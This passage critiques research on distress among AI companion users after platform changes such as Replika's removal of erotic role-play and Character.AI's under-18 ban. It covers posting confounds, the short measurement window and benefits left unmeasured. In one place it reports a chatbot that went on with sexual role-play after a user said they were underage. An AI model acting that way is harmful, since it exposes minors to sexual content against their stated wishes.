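The analysis counts posts rather than people, so a jump in distress could come from a change in who posts. As a made-up example, suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, of which 5% express distress. A disruption then brings in 500 extra posts from people who rarely write, and 10% of those express distress. The overall share rises to 6.7%, a 36% increase in the odds that a post expresses distress, even though the regular users have not changed. The infrequent posters' distress could be real, but they may have felt the same way before the disruption.

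A controversial change could easily draw extra people to a companion app's forums. Daily posts on Replika forums quadrupled after the app removed erotic role-play. The three comparison forums cannot correct for such an influx, because the extra people would post about the companion app and not about films or Alexa.

Following the same accounts over time would help. Several of the same researchers did this in an earlier study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It compared 1,984 Replika users with similar Reddit users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or neither, over the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. Language suggesting loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more among the Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups.

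That result complicates the case against restrictions, since using a companion may itself have made some people worse off. But people may have started using the app before their first forum post. The researchers selected users from posts made since January 2023, so some may have first posted because Luka had just removed erotic role-play. Part of the apparent effect of using Replika could therefore come from the disruption.

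### Few events and a two-week window

The analysis included only 19 events, too few to compare the six types of change reliably. It therefore does not show whether a filter causes more distress than a shutdown, or whether a safety restriction causes more distress than a commercial one. It also gives no separate estimate for Replika.

Disruptions on the same platform may also overlap. OpenAI began rerouting emotional messages in September 2025, weeks after it replaced GPT-4o. If both events were in the analysis, the 90 days before the rerouting would include the anger over GPT-4o, and the jump after it would look smaller.

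Two weeks is long enough to capture users' first reaction, but not what happens afterwards. The model would show a decline in distress whether people adjusted, recreated the companion elsewhere, or the unhappiest users stopped posting. A 14-day window with one starting date could also miss much of the reaction to a restriction introduced in stages, such as Character.AI's ban for under-18s.

### People whom a restriction protects

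The study does not measure benefits. A teenager who stops receiving unwanted sexual messages is unlikely to post about it, whereas someone who has lost a companion may post every day. Half of the 30 events happened for safety or regulatory reasons, so this omission seriously limits any judgement of whether the events were worthwhile.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) includes a teenager's account of a chatbot that continued with sexual language and unwanted touching in a role-play after the user said they were underage. Other young users supported protection for minors but objected to sudden, total restrictions, because many used the apps for comfort or creativity.

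Some adults might also benefit from using companions less. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up heavy or personal use tended to report lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and the researchers measured later chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so loneliness could have led people to the chatbot rather than the reverse. The results therefore do not show that forcing someone to stop would make them better off.

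Do and colleagues intend companies to check their four factors before making a change. The factors cover only the risks of the disruption. A company deciding whether to introduce a safety filter would also need to estimate the harm the filter would prevent, for example by measuring how often users receive sexual messages after objecting or saying that they are minors.
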